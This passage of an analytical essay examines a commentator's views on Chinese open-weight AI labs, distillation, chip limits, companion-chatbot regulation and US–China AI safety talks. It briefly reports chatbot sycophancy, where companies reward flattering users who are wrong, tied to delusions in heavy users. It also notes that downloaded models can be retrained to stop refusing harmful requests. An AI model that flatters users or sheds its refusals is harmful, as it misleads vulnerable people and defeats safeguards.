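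Cloud companies can sell access to an open-weight model without paying the lab that trained it, which Wang called a free ride. This complicates Shao and Graylin's claim that foreign cloud companies relieve Chinese labs of an expense, because those companies also take income the labs might have earned. Moonshot evidently wants some of that income. Willison (2026) found that the Kimi K3 licence requires companies selling access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Stanford HAI considered the long-term viability of these business models uncertain.

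### Huawei, electricity and shared research

Shao has long thought that China could offset part of its disadvantage in chips. *The U.S. leads on chips, but China has an underrated advantage* (Shao, 2024) suggested that China might build AI infrastructure faster and more cheaply than the United States. In May 2025 she pointed to China's 246 green data centres and its aim of running all data centres on renewable power by the early 2030s, though she added "let's see". Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running chips, but companies still have to obtain them.

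In her V4 post, Shao wrote that Chinese labs also cope by doing research increasingly like departments in "one compute-constrained mega-lab", even though they compete for customers. DeepSeek works on basic model design and efficiency, and the other startups build on it in their own specialities. Employees of Chinese labs told her they were putting more effort into product behaviour while waiting for DeepSeek to publish lower-level improvements.

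This is some of her most useful reporting. As examples, Wang said that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 had adopted many components of DeepSeek's design and that Kimi 2.5 used a very similar one. Labs that share their results don't each have to use scarce computing power on the same experiments, which is a better reason for scarcity to favour openness than the savings on data centres. Shao acknowledges that the sharing is incomplete, because a lab can publish its weights but keep its training data and some methods private.

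She sees DeepSeek's work with Huawei as part of this shared research. Most AI developers use Nvidia's software, and adapting a model to Huawei's chips takes months of tedious engineering. People in Chinese AI circles told her that DeepSeek had delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips. "If true", she wrote, DeepSeek had accepted a delay to do work that would benefit every Chinese lab.

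Other, less flattering accounts attribute the delay to problems training the model. ChinaTalk reported a serious training failure in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was adapting to different chips, and SemiAnalysis also blamed Huawei chips for holding up training. Shao's sources described preparing the model for users, so both stages could have contributed to the delay.

Huawei cannot yet make up for the missing Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. But Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If so, Shao and Graylin's statement that Chinese labs were "barred" from top chips describes the rules more accurately than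 it describes the chips the labs had.

### Distillation and the remaining gap

Another explanation for cheap Chinese models is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This can save much of the work that went into the original. American labs accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. Shao and Graylin mention the accusation but respond only by returning to chip controls. That response doesn't rule out distillation, because a lab could both design an efficient model and distil a competitor's.

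Substantial evidence suggests that Moonshot trained on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused it of extracting 3.4 million of them, according to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*. Users later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and found signs of training data from an older Claude model, but not from Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, has nevertheless accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

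Distillation probably doesn't account for most of K3's ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi considered it clearly a factor but "nothing close to the whole story", and credited much of the improvement to how large the model is. The head of the model-ranking company Arena told The Information that K3 cast doubt on the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by copying.

Some distillation is permitted. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allowed it, and Wang said the team wanted others to use the model this way. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also accepts some distillation but objects when competitors use it to acquire another lab's capabilities cheaply. Wang doubts that AI companies should have the right to stop others training on their models' outputs. Even if he is right, distillation still affects costs. If American labs paid for some of the research behind a Chinese model, better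 design doesn't fully explain its low price.

Shao and Graylin also wrote that open models "may be no more than a few months behind" closed ones. Kotasthane and colleagues, writing in the same month, put the gap between Chinese and American labs at roughly six months. They also quote Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI and former head of Google China, as saying that Chinese companies were six to nine months behind.

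Shao and Graylin's stronger claim, that efficient Chinese models are reaching "capability parity", is harder to defend. They write that V4 Flash outperforms most top Western models, but the only score they give puts it one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna. When the larger V4 appeared in April 2026, Trivium China judged in *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) that it clearly lagged the leading American models. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up their research.

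### Whether Beijing will allow open release to continue

The Chinese government publicly supports openness. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. That month, however, the Financial Times reported that regulators led by the commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible limits. Kotasthane and colleagues, who cite the report, say one question was whether foreign users should still be able to download the weights of Chinese models freely.

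They expect gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028. Chinese labs might sell access to a new model for six months before publishing it, or require a licence to use the most capable models abroad. The forecast assumes that a few large companies will dominate the Chinese market, that foreign developers will find it costly to leave Chinese cloud services, and that further free releases will bring China little advantage. Only the market consolidation is well under way, so the date is speculative.

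Restrictions from Beijing would help test Shao's account. If chip scarcity drives openness, labs should want to keep publishing their models while chips are short, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind until at least 2030. If the labs closed their models before then on Beijing's orders, that would show that openness also depended on the government's consent. If they closed them voluntarily after catching up with the American labs, that would support Yang's 2024 remark about leaders and laggards.

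## Her views on AI safety, regulation and the US–China race

Shao thinks AI could be very dangerous, wants more regulation of immediate harms, especially to children, and believes that talk of a US–China race hinders such regulation. She says much less about how Chinese labs test their models. Much of what she has said about AI safety comes from a July 2025 interview with Analyse Asia and from episodes of her own podcast in which guests who specialise in policy do most of the explaining. She also discussed the subject in a Fortune commentary written with Graylin in August 2026.

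### Why she rejects the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the Analyse Asia interview, Shao called it "the holy grail for everyone in this space", but from talking to people in both countries, she thought it motivated American labs far more. She said Chinese labs asked how to build the best model, run it cheaply and sell it. That description fits Alibaba better than the more research-minded DeepSeek. It is also a poor guide to safety, since a model can help a criminal break into a computer whether or not its developer was aiming for AGI.

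She called the US-versus-China narrative "unproductive" and said that AI was not an arms race. She argued that knowledge and engineers move between countries, and that Chinese companies, like American ones, mostly want to make profitable products. She accepted that the narrative had political causes. As a Chinese Canadian, she also worried that people were conflating a country, an ethnicity and a technology, and she did not want to see xenophobia rise.

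These are good reasons to treat Chinese companies as ordinary businesses, but they don't rule out a race, because governments can compete over AI even if the companies building it think mostly about customers. Shao also said that physical borders could no longer stop digital development, yet Beijing later barred Manus's leaders from leaving China. She mentioned national security and the military only in passing, and compared AI to the internet.

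In the same answer she asked whether people should be collaborating, because the technology was "potentially very dangerous for our next generation, for humanity as a whole". She then listed regulation, a better understanding of safety, and restrictions, and said, "sure, it hinders development in some ways, but it's a very short-term approach." She could have meant that restrictions are short-sighted, or that it is short-sighted to reject them because they slow development. The context suggests she was defending restrictions, since she next said that the race narrative was bad for future generations. But the transcript Analyse Asia published is edited, and the sentence is too ambiguous to quote as a clear statement for or against regulation.

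### Companion chatbots and children

Shao told Analyse Asia that companion chatbots, or "fake boyfriends, fake girlfriends", were extremely popular in Asia and "borderline need regulatory control, especially with kids".

She returned to the subject in *China vs. Silicon Valley*, the first episode of her podcast, with Jasmine Sun, an independent writer on technology culture. They discussed "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that develop during intense use of a chatbot. Sun said a friend who had worked in AI ended up in hospital after such an experience. She thought these cases usually began with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Product managers track how often and how long people use a chatbot, and Sun was sure a more flattering version would do better on those measures. She therefore doubted companies would fix the problem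 unless someone made them.

Sun proposed that if a company knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations, it should end conversations before that point. Sun also wanted companies to publish their tests for sycophancy and share anonymised figures on how many users show signs of psychosis.

Shao, who was two weeks from giving birth, said she feared what the technology might mean for her children. She thought some developers were so driven by a grand mission that they gave little thought to its everyday consequences. She agreed with Sun about transparency, did not expect companies to volunteer the information, and wanted more regulation of "immediate issues".

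In another episode, *AI Governance From Brussels to Beijing*, she told George Chen, a former Meta policy executive now at the consultancy The Asia Group, that AI lacked shared minimum rules like those that make homicide illegal everywhere. She also relayed a Kuaishou representative's claim that removing the watermark from AI-generated content is a criminal offence in China. Shao thought this might sound extreme but was "very needed" to stop deepfakes. She did not name the law, and the representative's remark isn't enough to confirm that removing a watermark is a crime.

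She told Chen that motherhood had changed how she felt about Singapore. When she was single, she hated how closely watched everything felt. Now, she said, "I rather give them all my data so they can protect me." That change helps explain why she is comfortable with strict rules that many American readers would find intrusive.

China has since regulated companion chatbots. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, described a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic AI", meaning AI that behaves like a person, and warned that it could significantly burden developers. The government finalised the rule that spring, with protections for all users against self-harm and addiction, and stronger ones for minors and the elderly. For example, parents must give permission and can limit how a child uses the system.

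According to Sixth Tone, Tencent removed the companion service from Yuanbao on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qwen app shut its own down immediately. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months, until 15 October, to move their data to Maoxiang, another of its apps. Sixth Tone also reports that companies had already begun tightening control of these services, mainly because of sexual content, so the new rule was probably not the only reason for these changes.

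Shao got roughly what she had asked for, less than a year after the Analyse Asia interview. But she had been thinking mainly of children, and the closures affected adults too. Just Security reported that some parents were relieved, while some adult users mourned chatbots they had trained to speak like a dead partner or relative. It also described the rule as unusual because the rule treats emotional dependency as a harm in itself, even if the chatbot says nothing dangerous.

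### Jobs and social stability

Shao's most detailed discussion of Chinese policy is her April 2026 interview with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published as *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*. Sheehan, who has followed Chinese AI regulation closely since 2021, sometimes asks groups of American and Chinese policy specialists to rank the risks of AI. In early 2024, the Chinese participants ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. About a year later, some of them told him that thinking in China had changed a great deal, and he came to see this as perhaps the largest shift in how China views AI's risks.

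Two of his Chinese contacts traced the official concern to an incident in Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing driverless taxis. A taxi company said in an open letter that ride-hailing and driverless cars were taking drivers' livelihoods, and a few days later a Baidu car hit a pedestrian. The injuries don't seem to have been serious, but the online argument was big enough for officials to notice.

The government has tried to calm people as well as protect their jobs. Sheehan said it had told online platforms to restrain posts warning that anyone who didn't adopt the agent OpenClaw would be left behind. Labour mediation bodies have declared that employers can't legally dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs, and must rehire those dismissed for that reason. Sheehan wasn't sure this would do more than slow job losses.

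Shao agreed that officials were worried but thought the anxiety was limited to "a relatively elite group of people". She said only 30 percent of the Chinese workforce does knowledge work. Most others work in services, factories and small businesses that keep few records and settle matters through "a wink" or "a look", so AI has little to work from. In her view, the government's top priority is social stability, and it cares more about scooter and taxi drivers than about office workers.

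Her point about informal businesses is useful, and Sheehan largely accepted it, but she gave no source for the 30 percent. The Wuhan dispute also shows a weakness in her argument. Informal work may be hard for an office agent to take over but still be exposed to other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars, which don't need a taxi company's paperwork to replace its drivers.

Sheehan also doubted that Beijing could safely worry less about graduates. Some of the protest movements most dangerous to Chinese governments began among students at elite universities, and officials' relatives tend to have the office jobs that AI threatens. The two agree that fear of unrest shapes policy but differ over whose unrest Beijing fears most.

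### What "safety" means, and what the labs do

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translations of official documents can mislead. Sheehan explained that in the United States, "AI safety" often refers to the concerns of people who expect AI to surpass humans and perhaps cause a catastrophe. A Chinese document that uses *anquan* may instead be about hacking or other threats to networks. He warned against taking every use of the word as evidence that China shares American fears of catastrophe.

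Sheehan did see those fears spreading in China. Organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an AI safety governance framework in autumn 2024 and a second version a year later. The second discussed large-scale risks more often and in somewhat more depth. The regulator also has binding rules that make companies register models, test them before release and label AI-generated images. But its first priority has been political content and ideology, and he knew of no binding Chinese rule that required safeguards against catastrophic risks.

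Chen used "safety" in a more everyday sense, mainly to mean protecting children, women and other vulnerable users from harassment and similar harms. He told Shao that responsible AI rests on security, safety and privacy, and he thought a company should consider all three before building a product. Microsoft has legal, security and enforcement teams for this, while a startup may have one lawyer and one policy manager for everything. Shao pointed out that AI coding tools now make it much easier to launch a product, so the problem could grow.

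Chen's account is plausible, but his example of good practice was American, and the startup clients he described had backing from global investors or leading Silicon Valley figures. His account is therefore little evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot staff their safety work. He was also describing ordinary product safety, which a company can do well without testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

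Shao seems to have written little about how particular Chinese labs test for such dangers. In the April interview, Sheehan said that the labs' work was hard to see from outside, but he was fairly confident that their testing was much less sophisticated and intensive than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Other evidence supports him. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and others signed a pledge that proposed a system for testing models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) used that pledge as an example of how foreign observers can see more agreement with China than there is. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that Chinese companies neither test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release nor follow published safety policies. This is one writer's judgement, and labs may run tests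 they don't publish.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main job of China's national AI safety institute was to represent the country in international discussions, and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise called it more of an "engagement platform" than a system of supervision. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the research institute CAICT ranked loss of control over AI as a "medium-low" priority. It considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring.

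Sheehan considered the gap in testing fairly normal, because labs that are behind expect others to reach the dangerous capabilities first and concentrate on catching up. That explanation is less comforting now that those labs may be only months behind. It is also less comforting for open-weight models. Shao is well placed to find out more, because lab employees already talk to her about model design and product strategy. She could ask them who tests a model for dangerous capabilities and whether the results have ever delayed a release.

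### Open against closed

In the Fortune commentary, Shao and Graylin argue that "the true race is really between open and closed" models, and that readers should ask whom a model is for and how people use it. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on machines in the United States, keep its data there and pay less. Shao and Graylin therefore think banning such models would hurt the United States more than China. They suggest that the only reason to ban open models near the frontier "may be an anti-competitive one".

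Four months earlier, Shao had told Sheehan that Chinese companies seemed to be starting to keep their most advanced models closed because they needed a return on their investment. If labs switch between open and closed models whenever their finances require it, the race has no lasting division between an open side and a closed one.

Shao and Graylin acknowledge the danger that criminals or terrorists could misuse open models. They argue that if that concern is sincere, the US and China have even more reason to "collaborate and embrace open-source". They propose shared safety guidelines and methods for evaluating models, and perhaps permanent institutions later. Each country would continue its own national security work, but both would treat civilian AI as a "global public good".

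The reply treats a good reason for the two countries to cooperate, that misuse by criminals threatens both, as a reason to publish more models. It may instead be a reason to publish fewer. The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous user or correct a fault for everyone at once, but it can't recall the copies after releasing the weights. People can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests, which takes far less computing power than building the model did.

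Shao and Graylin answer neither objection. They could say that people misuse closed models too, and that publishing weights lets more researchers find and fix problems. Those are real benefits, but they depend on how much harm the model could do. Their proposal for shared evaluations would be most useful before a release, when a lab can still decide to keep the weights private. The commentary doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. (China's second safety framework, Sheehan said, also worried about open models, mainly because a fault in one could spread to every system built on it.)

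Another objection is that the rivalry has real security grounds. A model that finds bugs in a bank's software can also find them for an intelligence agency, and neither government can easily check how the other uses such a model. Shao and Graylin propose separating civilian AI from national security programmes. That may work for a medical app, but it is much harder with a general-purpose model that anyone, including an army, can download.

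Their language may also put off the American officials they need to persuade. Chen told Shao that China's premier, Li Qiang, had called AI a public good, and that Beijing and Washington were competing over who would write the global rules for it. The idea may be right, but an official in Washington could reasonably hear it as China's position in that competition.

The commentary also overstates the cost of the race. It says the arms race narrative will "suck up a trillion dollars this year", but that figure is the expected capital spending of large American technology companies. Much of that spending would presumably continue without a Chinese rival, because the companies also compete with one another and have customers to serve.

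### What the two governments have agreed

Sheehan told Shao in April that he had "very, very low expectations" that official talks would produce a binding agreement. He preferred "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would handle safety in its own way while specialists met to compare methods and share good ideas. The specialists would not have to trust each other, because a detailed conversation would soon show whether the other side had thought seriously about a problem. Shao hoped for more agreement, at least on protecting children.

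Shao and Graylin were more hopeful in August. They thought that the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing had created room for safety talks, and that Xi's September visit to Washington was a chance to resume them. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI in May.

The U.S. and China made more progress in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the governments held their first AI dialogue even as Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after the summit, both sides said they would set up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and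 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

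Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control. At the regional summit there, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

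Shao and Graylin were right that the September visit would revive the talks, but the results look more like Sheehan's modest version of cooperation than the shared guidelines and institutions they proposed. The governments have mostly agreed on ways to exchange information and warn each other. The clearest principle they have announced concerns military AI, which Shao and Graylin had expected each country to pursue separately.

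The rivalry also continued, and a day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new US restrictions on AI chips were among the tests facing the truce.
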